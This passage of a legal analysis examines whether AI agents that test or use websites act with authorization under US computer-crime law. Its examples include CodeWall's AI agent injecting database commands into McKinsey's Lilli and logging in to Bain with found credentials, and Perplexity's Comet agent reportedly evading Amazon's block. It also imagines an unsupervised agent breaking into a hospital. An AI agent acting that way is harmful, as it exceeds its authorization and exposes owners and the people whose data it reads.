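These figures are approximate. Pwnkit's makers keep the raw data private, so outsiders cannot check how they sorted the policies, and a keyword search cannot reliably distinguish a ban on crude scanners from a ban on every kind of agent. They also have an interest in the answer, which determines where their own tool can run. So many policies are silent that the overall picture depends on how one reads them. Up to 459 of the 590 programs are open to agents on some terms if silence counts as permission, but the number falls to 200 if it counts as refusal.

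The audit takes the stricter view that, since HackerOne revised its code in May 2026, silence "is not implicit consent". The code contains no such rule. It tells members to obey each program's limits on automation and encourages them to use AI responsibly. Prins's advice to companies in July 2025 also leans towards permission. He suggested that programs which restrict automated testing consider rewording those rules, "treat AIs like humans" and judge the quality of the reports. However, he was trying to persuade HackerOne's customers, who were free to ignore him.

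HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January, a clause that companies can adopt alongside the Gold Standard one and that gives similar protection to good-faith AI research. "AI research" here means testing *of* AI systems that the company owns or controls. The announcement does not mention testing *by* AI agents, so the clause leaves the gap open. It describes researchers such as a person who probes a company's chatbot by hand, and it offers no protection to an agent that attacks the same company's payroll system.

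Even this clause would have been hard to apply to Lilli. Lilli is an AI platform, the kind of system the clause covers, but the agent got in through an ordinary database flaw. Kiledjian described the episode as a conventional security failure on a platform that happens to run AI. Neither McKinsey nor CodeWall has said that the clause applied.

The case for reading silence about agents as permission starts from how companies draft these policies. AlixPartners lists the *systems* that testers may touch and excludes every service not on the list. For *methods*, it instead lists the ones it does not authorize, so a reader would naturally conclude that a method not on that list is allowed. If an agent is a method of testing, silence about agents is permission to use them. NCC Group's ban on scanners also shows that a company can rule out a method in a few words.

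The argument for this view starts from what the system's owner intended to allow. Many companies wrote their policies when testing meant a person at a keyboard, perhaps with a scanner running, who could recognise a payroll file and stop. A company that accepted this risk did not necessarily accept software that works through the night, follows every path it finds and reads thousands of records before anyone looks. The policies are also addressed to "researchers", and AlixPartners, for example, expects them to use judgment by verifying who owns a system before testing it and asking when they are unsure. On this view, an agent running alone is a new kind of participant, and a list of forbidden methods does not establish whether it may take part.

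The two sides therefore differ mainly on whether the agent is a researcher's tool or a replacement for the researcher. Where a person has read the policy, set the agent's limits and will check its findings, it is more natural to see the agent as a tool, and the policy's silence about agents is reasonable ground for going ahead. The permissive reading is also stronger on HackerOne than elsewhere. A company that runs its program there has chosen a platform whose published rules expect hackbots and require human validation, and it can forbid hackbots with one line in its policy. A company that posts a policy on its own website has made no such choice, so an operator who finds nothing there about agents would do better to ask before starting.

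## The view that technical barriers, not written policies, decide

According to a third view, access controls such as logins mostly determine who may use a computer, so a written policy's silence about agents usually doesn't matter. A person is authorized if the controls let them in, and unauthorized if they have to defeat the controls. Under this view, ignoring a rule on a web page may break a contract, but it is not a computer crime. If this view is right, CodeWall's position depends more on how McKinsey built Lilli than on McKinsey's disclosure policy.

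### *Van Buren* and the gates test

Supporters of this view rely mainly on *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court's first major decision on the CFAA. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had valid access to the database, but only for police work. Prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access, and the federal appeals court for Georgia upheld his conviction.

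The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 on 3 June 2021. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, the Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering a computer with authorization and then obtaining information from areas that are off limits, such as particular files, folders or databases. Van Buren had access to the licence-plate database, so his reason for searching it did not matter.

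Part of the argument was about the word "so" in the CFAA's definition, which requires that the offender obtain information he is "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering the circumstances in which the officer obtained the information, including his purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, read it as referring only to whether he obtained the information through access he had, as the technology-policy site Project DISCO explains.

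Barrett wrote that liability for both kinds of unauthorized access "stems from a gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot enter certain areas within it. Orin Kerr, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this test. His *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) concludes that breaking a promise online or violating a website's terms of service is not a crime under the CFAA. Van Buren was an insider, but the test also applies to outsiders with no permission at all, and a prosecutor would describe CodeWall as one.

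The majority also worried about what the government's reading would criminalise. If every breach of a computer-use policy were an offence, Barrett wrote, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals". Her examples, quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, included an employee who reads the news on a work computer and a person who embellishes an online dating profile. Companies write their terms of service alone and can change them at any time, so criminal liability for every breach would let them define federal crimes.

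However, in footnote 8 the Court declined to decide whether only technological, or "code-based", limits can close a gate, or whether the test "also looks to limits contained in contracts or policies". Footnote 9 gives some support to the technological reading, because it connects authorization with authentication, the process by which a computer checks a user's credentials. According to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, Barrett cited Kerr's work five times but did not adopt the code-based test he had proposed.

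Kerr found footnote 8 puzzling because the Court had just refused to enforce a written policy. His best explanation was that the Court had decided the CFAA is a trespass law and left lower courts to work out which barriers count. EFF read the footnote narrowly, arguing that a company could not easily turn a limit on *why* people use a system into a limit on access by rewording it. Under either reading, a tester who enters a system that a disclosure policy puts out of scope could still face a CFAA claim.

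### Public pages

The best-known later case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The data company hiQ Labs used software to collect information from public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block its bots. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, sided with hiQ. According to *Scraping Public Websites (Still) Isn't a Crime, Court of Appeals Declares* (Crocker, 2022), the court held that the CFAA "likely" does not bar scraping a public website against its owner's wishes.

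The court reasoned that the words "without authorization" only make sense where people ordinarily need permission. A computer that hosts public pages has "no gates to lift or lower in the first place". An owner who blocks one visitor from a page that everyone else can read has banned that visitor but has not made the page private. The court said only "likely" because it was reviewing a preliminary injunction and did not finally decide the CFAA claim.

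LinkedIn still won in the end. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, a district court found in November 2022 that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The companies settled the next month, with a judgment that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A contract claim requires an agreement, so a tester who never accepted a company's terms may not be bound by them. But an operator that cites a disclosure policy as its permission would find it hard to deny accepting the policy's conditions.

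### Workplace rules

*NRA Group v. Durenleau* applied the gates test to a workplace dispute. NRA Group's *Application for Recall and Stay of the Mandate* (2025) reprints the opinion of the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. In January 2021 Nicole Durenleau, a manager at the debt-collection firm NRA, was at home with COVID when she learned that a state licence had to be renewed that day. She had forgotten a password she needed, so she gave her login details to a colleague, Jamie Badaczewski, who logged in as Durenleau and found the password in a spreadsheet. The next day Badaczewski logged in again and emailed her the whole spreadsheet. NRA's rules prohibited employees from sharing passwords for any reason.

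NRA sued both women and lost in the Third Circuit. The judges wrote that "the gates were up, even if the road signs" told the women to turn back, as quoted by the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. They held that "absent evidence of code-based hacking", an employer cannot use the CFAA against current employees for breaching workplace computer-use policies. The court first ruled in August 2025 and replaced its opinion in October without changing the result.

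NRA objected that the court had decided a question that footnote 8 left open. It also argued that the women had bypassed technical controls, including a firewall, and that other appeals courts had described using a colleague's login as unauthorized. The argument about logins has some force, because a password check is the clearest example of a gate, and Badaczewski passed it with a colleague's login. NRA's complaint that the judges had worried about criminal liability in a civil suit is weaker, because Congress used the same words to define the crime and the civil claim. In January 2026, Law360 reported that NRA had asked the Supreme Court to pause the ruling.

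The holding covers current employees, whom the employer has already given access. CodeWall had no such status at McKinsey. An operator relying on *Durenleau* must first show that the system was open to its agent. Only then can it argue that violating the rest of the policy did not make the access unauthorized.

### Free accounts

Many websites require an account but let anyone open one, so they are neither fully public nor limited to people the owner has chosen. *Ryanair v. Booking* involved such a site. Ryanair accused Booking.com and related companies of using bots, mostly through outside vendors, to collect its fares and resell its tickets. It had sent them cease-and-desist letters and built a program called Shield to block the bots. According to McCarthy (2024), in *Ryanair v. Booking CFAA Trial Ends with Strangest Possible Outcome*, the dispute focused on the CFAA partly because Irish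 law governed Ryanair's terms of use, so the airline could not rely on them in this case.

In *Ryanair DAC v. Booking Holdings Inc* (June 2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware treated the public part of Ryanair's website separately from the rest. Anyone could look up flights, so collecting fares was not access without authorization, even after Ryanair sent the companies a letter telling them to stop. Ryanair's Shield program did not change this, because it identified unwanted visitors to an open site and did not check who was entitled to enter.

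Reaching the payment page required an account. The court called such pages "quasi-private" and held that entering them after a cease-and-desist letter could be unauthorized, even though anyone could sign up for free. An owner that requires accounts can make decisions about each one. But the claim under § 1030(a)(2) failed because the payment page contained only information that users had typed in themselves, so the companies had obtained nothing from it.

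Three other CFAA claims against Booking.com went to trial in July 2024. The jury rejected the conspiracy claim but found for Ryanair on the other two and put its loss at exactly $5,000, the minimum for a civil suit. McCarthy (2025), in *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping*, blamed this improbable figure on a confusing jury instruction. In January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware overturned the verdict in *Ryanair DAC v. Booking.com B.V* (2025) because Ryanair had not proved even $5,000 in losses. Ryanair had claimed $9,912 for checking customers' identities, but it had passed that cost on to the customers.

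The judge did not withdraw the earlier ruling on authorization. Ryanair appealed on loss, but the companies reached a ticket-sales deal in August 2025 and, Travel Extra reported, agreed to end the appeal. The distinction between open pages and free accounts is therefore one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

The January 2025 decision also means that CodeWall, a London start-up, cannot count on its location to keep it outside the CFAA. Booking.com argued that the CFAA should not cover a dispute between two European companies over computers in Europe, but the judge disagreed because Ryanair's website also sold flights to American customers.

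Two appellate decisions in 2026 largely did not change what counts as a gate. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit gave "loss" a meaning broader than technological harm in *Moxie v. Nielsen*. This makes it easier for an owner to sue, but does not affect whether the access was authorized. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit considered who "accesses" a website when a user's AI browser visits it.

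### The letter in *Power Ventures*

The Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* fits the barrier view less well. Power ran a website that let people see their social-network accounts in one place. Facebook users gave Power their login details, which it used to collect data and trigger messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, but Power carried on. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke Power's access despite the users' consent, and that access after the letter violated the CFAA.

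The same court held that breaking Facebook's terms of service was not enough by itself. One reason for treating the letter differently is that it notifies a particular company that it must stop, while few people read a website's terms. But the letter did not change Facebook's login system, which still accepted the users' passwords and so allowed the access that the letter prohibited.

In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit preserved *Power Ventures* by limiting it to data behind a login, and the Delaware court followed that reading. McCarthy, in his article on the Ryanair trial, doubted that *Power Ventures* was still good law after the later district-court case *X Corp. v. CCDH*. A California judge nevertheless relied on *Power Ventures* in March 2026, when she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit vacated that order in August because it thought the user, not Perplexity,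 was accessing the site, which left the rule on revocation in place.

For now, at least in the Ninth Circuit, a cease-and-desist letter can end permission to use pages behind a login, but not public pages. Under this rule, a company with a generous disclosure policy could still withdraw one operator's permission by writing to that operator.

### Whether words can open a gate

Most of these disputes are about whether an owner's words can make access unlawful. Price instead claims that McKinsey's words made lawful an intrusion that would otherwise have been a crime. It does not follow from *Van Buren* that they could, and under a strict version of the barrier view they could not. Footnote 9 of the opinion describes a kind of authorization that depends on whether a user's "credentials allow him to proceed past a computer's access gate". A tester who breaks in has no credentials, even if the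 policy permits the break-in.

This strict version would make penetration testers criminals. Companies routinely pay them to break through company logins, and a written agreement with the owner protects them. If that agreement can authorize a break-in, there is no obvious reason why a written policy addressed to the public could not.

The owner-consent argument starts from the owner's control over the barrier. A login is one way for the owner to tell people to stay out, and the owner can make an exception by issuing a password or by telling someone to try getting in without one. Some of the courts' language supports this. Business Law Today's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* reports that the court in *Durenleau* said an employee has authorization when the employer "approves or sanctions his admission to that computer". In *hiQ*, the judges associated authorization with people whom the owner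 has "specially recognized or admitted". A clause that declares research authorized seems to admit everyone who meets its conditions. *Power Ventures* also supports the argument, because it treated a letter as able to end permission even when the software still let the user in. By the same reasoning, a policy should be able to grant permission to a tester whom the software still blocks.

On this view, a written policy can authorize access but cannot make it unauthorized. The two positions are consistent because the reasons for distrusting terms of service do not apply to consent. Barrett was worried that private companies could turn ordinary users into criminals, and consent can only reduce the number of criminals. The rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, also favours both the user who broke a website's terms and the tester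 who relied on an invitation.

A policy that authorizes access only on certain conditions poses a harder problem. If breaking any condition ends the authorization, breaking a company's rules becomes a crime, which the majority in *Van Buren* wanted to avoid. But if the conditions have no legal effect, an owner that invites someone to test one server has authorized access to its whole network.

The distinction in *Van Buren* between areas and circumstances helps determine which policy violations make access unauthorized. Suppose a policy opens a company's customer website to testing but leaves out its payroll system. The policy never authorized access to payroll, so an agent that breaks in there is in the same position as any other intruder. By contrast, a rule that a person must review each report before submission resembles the rule that Van Buren could search the database only for police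 work. Breaking such a rule should not turn authorized access into a crime.

Rules about personal data are difficult to classify as limits on areas or on conduct. AlixPartners denies any authorization to access client data, which looks like a limit on areas. But a rule that testers must stop when they see personal information governs their conduct inside a database they were allowed to enter. Treating that rule as a limit on areas would better protect the people whose data is in the database, but treating it as a limit on conduct would be closer to *Van Buren*. If McKinsey's policy covered Lilli, this choice could decide whether the agent exceeded its authorization when it went on to read employees' search histories.

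### Kerr's norms and Grimmelmann's consent

Kerr's theory of gates is less mechanical than "code-based" suggests. His article *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) distinguishes real barriers from "speed bumps", which slow a visitor down but do not make entry a trespass. The difference depends partly on shared views about what counts as private space. Physical trespass works similarly, since people understand that they may walk into a shop during opening hours but not climb through its back window.

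Kerr thinks the authentication test usually draws this line correctly on the internet. In his view, getting around a block on an IP address (the number that identifies a connection) is only passing a speed bump, while getting around an account ban may be crossing a real barrier, because the owner has taken control of who may enter. The Delaware court relied on this distinction when it treated Ryanair's accounts differently from Shield.

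The theory explains why a login counts for more than a puzzle meant to stop bots. It is less helpful for autonomous agents because people do not yet share expectations about them, as the disagreement over silent policies shows. EFF also read *Van Buren* as a warning against any analogies to physical trespass, since the majority relied on the technical meaning of words such as "access".

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, argued in *Consenting to Computer Use* (2016) that authorization is a form of consent, so it depends more on what the owner allows than on what the user does. He distinguished the factual question of which uses the owner has actually agreed to from the legal question of which uses a court will treat the owner as having agreed to. Courts often treat these as one question.

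This separation explains the asymmetry. A website's terms may clearly show that the owner does not consent to fake names, and a court can accept that as a fact but still refuse to treat using one as a crime. When the owner does consent, the court has much less reason to override that decision. A login and a disclosure policy are then both evidence of whether the owner consents, and a specific invitation to test the login should outweigh the general restriction that the login implies.

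The two theories lead to the same result for many disclosure policies. Kerr could say that people commonly understand a bug bounty as an invitation to get past barriers, and Grimmelmann could say that the owner has consented. The results are more likely to differ when an owner's wishes are unusual. If a company wanted only human testers but never said so, Kerr would ask what people generally understand such an invitation to cover. Grimmelmann would first ask what the company had agreed to, and then whether a court should hold a tester to an unstated limit.

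Grimmelmann's account seems better suited to disclosure policies, because it explains how a written policy can authorize access that a technical barrier blocks. But it leaves operators less certain of what is authorized, since they can test in a second whether a page needs a password but may need a lawyer to work out what a policy permits.

### An endpoint with no login

Even the barrier can be hard to identify. Suppose a company has an internal search tool that employees log in to use. One endpoint, an address where the software accepts requests, does not check who sent them. An ordinary request to it returns nothing sensitive, but an agent finds the endpoint, inserts database commands into a request and gets back employees' private messages. CodeWall described a similar case at McKinsey.

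The Delaware court wrote that access is "without authorization" only if "some sort of authentication mechanism" limits entry. The company put the endpoint on the internet and required no password, so anyone could use it. The company may have meant to install an authentication mechanism, but outsiders can't be expected to obey a barrier that exists only in its plans. When the agent sent a request, the company's own software responded by running the code the company had installed.

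A footnote in a 2014 Third Circuit opinion gives this view some support. Andrew Auernheimer and an associate had collected iPad users' email addresses from an AT&T server, which supplied them to anyone who sent a valid device number. The court threw out Auernheimer's conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. In the footnote, which discussed New Jersey's hacking law, the court said nobody had shown that the men got past a password or a code-based barrier. But their requests had the form the server expected, unlike the agent's.

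**The gate is closed.** The agent was free to contact the endpoint, but not to enter the database behind it. Under *Van Buren*, a database can be off limits even when the rest of the computer is open. The company had written software that was supposed to pass on only certain queries, and the agent got past it by making it mistake text for a command. The software was badly built, but it still counts as a code-based limit. The Delaware court made a similar point about Ryanair's account checks, saying that because they were fallible, someone might use deception to get in, but would still be doing so without authorization.

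An older precedent for this side is the Second Circuit's 1991 decision upholding the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet. The program got into computers partly through flaws in an email program and a user-lookup program, both of which accepted requests from outside. The court found the access unauthorized because Morris had not used these programs for anything related to their intended function. McKinsey is headquartered in New York, so a case about Lilli could come before courts that must follow *Morris*, though they would have to reconcile it with *Van Buren*.

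The stronger argument is that the gate was closed. In *hiQ*, LinkedIn had published the profiles and objected to one company's access to them. The company with the search tool never published its employees' messages, and nobody who used the endpoint normally would have seen them. A defendant could still argue from footnote 9 that only authentication counts as a gate, and the rule of lenity would give that argument some weight in a criminal trial. It would be harder to argue that the agent got in by accident, at least on CodeWall's account of Lilli, in which the agent needed fifteen attempts.

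CodeWall's three consulting-firm cases show how much the details matter:

| Firm | How the agent got in, according to CodeWall | State of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | An endpoint with no login ran database queries for anyone | The best case for an open gate, since the agent used a function the endpoint offered |
| McKinsey | An endpoint with no login gave up data after the agent inserted database commands | Disputed, but probably closed |
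| Bain | The agent logged in with a username and password from a publicly available file | Closed, since Bain required a login and had not issued those credentials to CodeWall |

If the gate at BCG was open, CodeWall did not need BCG's permission under § 1030(a)(2), and breaking the disclosure program's rules would at most breach a contract. But to defend its login at Bain as authorized, CodeWall would have to show that Bain's disclosure guidelines allowed it.

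## The view that the agent is a tool and its user's permission decides

The fourth view treats an AI agent as a tool, like a web browser. Anyone who may read a page may read it in Chrome or Firefox, and the browser needs no permission of its own. Likewise, on this view, the person using an agent is the one who accesses the computer, and the access is authorized if that person has permission.

The main case on this view is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users. It led to the first federal appellate ruling on who "accesses" a computer under the CFAA when an AI agent does the browsing. The case differs from CodeWall's in that Amazon relied on terms of service that restrict agents, whereas CodeWall relied on a document that it read as an invitation.

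### How Comet shops

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a phone charger. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains, the software then repeats these steps:

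- Comet requests a page from Amazon's servers, as any browser would, and displays it.
- The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers.
- Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
- The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which requests the next page.

Perplexity's defence relied on the fact that every request reaches Amazon from the customer's computer. Amazon based its claim on who was directing those requests, since software on Perplexity's servers decides what to click.

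### Amazon's terms, blocks and letter

Amazon and Perplexity had already argued about an earlier product. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter Amazon's lawyer sent to Perplexity on 31 October 2025, Perplexity had placed customers' orders in November 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. When Amazon complained, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms.

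In August 2025 Amazon found the agent in Perplexity's Comet working inside customers' accounts. Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves, but Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to follow the rule and added a technical block when Perplexity refused. Kaba wrote that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block.

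These are one side's allegations. Comet shares its open-source code with Chrome, and browsers built on that code often identify themselves as Chrome, so the label alone is weak evidence of a disguise. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for a workaround within a day.

The letter gave Perplexity until 3 November to identify its agent and stop evading Amazon's blocks. Kaba argued that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not letting customers add an item to an existing delivery. He also cited reports that attackers could hijack the Assistant to steal users' data. Perplexity replied in a blog post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), that Amazon was "blocking user choice with litigious bullying". *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) reports that Perplexity later argued that Amazon cared less about security than about shoppers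 seeing fewer advertisements.

Amazon sued Perplexity in early November under the CFAA and California's computer-access law. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass and wrote that using "code rather than a lockpick makes it no less unlawful".

### Judge Chesney's injunction

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case is pending. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on *Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit let Facebook revoke a company's access even though Facebook users had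 consented to it. According to Jones Day, no court had applied that rule to AI agents before. Chesney thought the question was close.

eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that her order barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there. She delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction before it took effect.

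Kieran McCarthy, the lawyer who also wrote about the Ryanair trial, was scathing about Chesney's reasoning. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, he complained that she had ignored the one new issue in the case, that Comet's agent acts as the user's delegate and does more than collect data. But Power Ventures also acted for its users, so calling the agent a delegate does not distinguish Perplexity's case from the older one.

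### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On appeal, Perplexity argued instead that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If that was right, Perplexity did not need anyone's permission, because it had not entered Amazon's computers.

At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then went in by itself, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. That analogy would have favoured Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, the court had imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank may throw him out even though his friend let him use the key.

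On 4 August 2026 the panel rejected this picture and vacated the injunction. It first found that only the customer's browser, not Perplexity itself, communicated with Amazon's servers. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that this distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, where the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's computer.

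The panel then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as its own tool to access Amazon's servers. Perplexity received the screenshots and issued the instructions, but the judges held that these activities "by themselves" did not amount to access. The customer accessed the servers, with the Assistant's help.

The panel then considered the Assistant itself. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the panel read "whoever" as referring to a person. It held that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges cited a definition of "whoever" that Congress wrote for the federal firearms laws, but the general definition for federal statutes is much the same. Both definitions include companies, so they cover Perplexity even though they exclude the Assistant. The panel's decision in Perplexity's favour therefore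 depended on its findings about who was using the tool.

The judges also invoked the rule of lenity. If Perplexity had illegally accessed Amazon's computers, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy a phone charger might have committed a crime by helping it. The panel did not want to read an ambiguous anti-hacking statute that way.

The panel's reasoning seems weakest on California's law, which also covers a person who *causes* access. Perplexity's instructions cause the next page request in an ordinary sense of the word. The panel held that the inquiry still focused on the person "accessing or causing the access", and that this was the customer. That result is defensible because nothing happens until the customer asks for something, but the customer and Perplexity can both cause the same access.

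The panel was also unpersuaded by Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the judges considered weak and abstract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

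### What the panel left open

Because the panel found no access by Perplexity, it did not decide whether the access was authorized, and it did not need to decide whether Amazon had lost at least $5,000, the usual threshold for a civil suit. The panel was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far.

The judges expressly left tort claims open. In a footnote quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), they added that Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". Wilson Sonsini lists claims the ruling does not affect, including trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property, here Amazon's servers) and claims under the DMCA's ban on bypassing technical protections.

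The panel also limited its holding to the Assistant's interactions with Amazon. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for CFAA liability if an agent has more autonomy, its maker controls it more closely, or the maker's servers contact the website directly.

### Rehearing and the return to the district court

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reports a further concern that the ruling might "occupy the field" in an area with so little case law.

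The complaint about fact-finding has some force. Appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's findings unless they are clearly wrong, and Chesney had found that Perplexity entered the accounts. The panel instead took guidance on the technology from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity. EFF later quoted the court's remark that EFF's explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". But once it is clear how the software works, appeals courts decide for themselves whether that counts as "access", because the question is about the meaning of a statute. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit turned Amazon down and left the ruling in place.

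Amazon went back to the district court with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 21 September 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The panel's most important finding about those servers was that they never contact Amazon's. If Amazon can disprove that, the main difference between this case and *Power Ventures* disappears.

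The amended complaint also relies on contract law. Perplexity could reply that, as the maker of a browser, it never accepted Amazon's terms. The accounts it managed in 2024 weaken that argument, because customers usually accept Amazon's terms when they open an account.

In the same week, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. It told customers who sent Muse to shop that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, these customers are the ones accessing the site, so notifying them could matter under *Power Ventures*. But they could still log in and shop by hand. Amazon had restricted how they used their access without withdrawing it, and after *Van Buren* such a restriction probably does not support a hacking claim.

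### Whether a platform may refuse a customer's delegate

Supporters of the account holder argue that the customer is already entitled to view the account, compare prices and place an order. An assistant that does the same things on the customer's instructions obtains nothing that Amazon was keeping from the customer. People have always asked relatives and secretaries to shop for them, and shops rarely ask whom a purchase is for. If a shop could bring a hacking claim because it disliked an assistant, it would control which software its customers may use on their own computers.

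That prospect worried groups other than AI companies. EFF filed its brief with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and others. EFF says it regularly advises developers who fear CFAA claims merely because they make tools that help other people use websites in new ways. The American Civil Liberties Union and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute also backed Perplexity, in ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026).

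Amazon's argument starts from its ownership of the computers. It lets customers in on certain terms, and agreeing to serve a customer does not commit it to serving anyone or anything the customer sends. An Amazon spokesperson, quoted by Constantin, compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon must also deal with the consequences if someone hijacks an agent inside a customer's account. In its petition for rehearing, it said website owners are "entitled, and best positioned, to guard against" the dangers from such agents.

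The comparison with restaurants is weaker than it looks. A delivery app stands between the diner and the restaurant, takes the order and often charges both. With Comet, the customer deals with Amazon directly, through the customer's own account. The security argument is better, because a hijacked agent can cause harm that neither the customer nor Perplexity will necessarily pay for. But the panel did not find Amazon's evidence of that danger convincing.

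The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity because it classed the Assistant as a tool, without choosing between these positions. A tool does not enter separately from its user, so the platform can refuse only the customer. A delegate is a separate person or company that enters with someone else's permission, and *Power Ventures* still allows a platform to refuse a delegate access to pages behind a login. The ruling therefore does not establish that account holders may share their access with whomever they like.

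The categories are hard to apply to Comet because it fits both descriptions. The customer chooses what to buy, and Perplexity's software determines how to buy it. Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy published his analysis, is more doubtful than McCarthy. He pointed out that the ruling gives courts reason to examine what each developer does to help its users, and that a developer that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" becomes the one accessing the site. Goldman expects inconsistent results and high legal costs.

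He recalled two older cases that support different conclusions. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers of a remote video-recording service made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though the company owned the equipment. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, ticket brokers seem to have run software that RMG supplied, and RMG helped by routing their requests through its own internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself on several legal theories.

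*Cablevision* shows that a court can treat the customer as the actor even when the company's machines do the work. The Perplexity panel instead gave great weight to whose computer sent the request, so Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use. A developer that follows this advice gets better protection under the CFAA by moving some software onto the customer's computer. The software's location is an odd basis for deciding who committed a federal crime, because the customer can ask for the same charger and the agent can click the same buttons either way.

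McCarthy nevertheless welcomed the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. That seems right as to the CFAA. Amazon can refuse to serve a customer, sue for breach of contract and build better blocks without treating a person who uses a shopping assistant as part of a break-in.

### An agent that picks its own target

The ruling removes one possible defence for CodeWall. If only a person or a company can access a computer, CodeWall cannot say that its agent, and nobody else, broke into Lilli. The company whose model CodeWall was apparently paying for by the token was in something like Perplexity's position, since it processed information and sent back output remotely. CodeWall was closer to the position of Amazon's customer, because it started the agent and wanted the result.

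But unlike Amazon's customer, CodeWall had no account with the company whose system its agent entered, and no McKinsey employee asked the agent to log in on their behalf. If the user's permission decides, the agent had only as much permission as McKinsey's disclosure policy gave CodeWall.

In its ruling, the panel treated the agent as its user's tool, which gives some support to operators who read a policy's silence about agents as permission. The support is modest because the panel never considered what Amazon had authorized.

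A harder problem is that Comet's customers choose the shop and what to buy, but an operator may leave the choice of target to the agent. The panel could treat the customer as the one who accessed Amazon partly because the customer had directed the Assistant to go there. If an operator tells an agent to "find and test companies that have disclosure policies" and goes to bed, the agent might break into a hospital network that the operator has never heard of and didn't direct it to.

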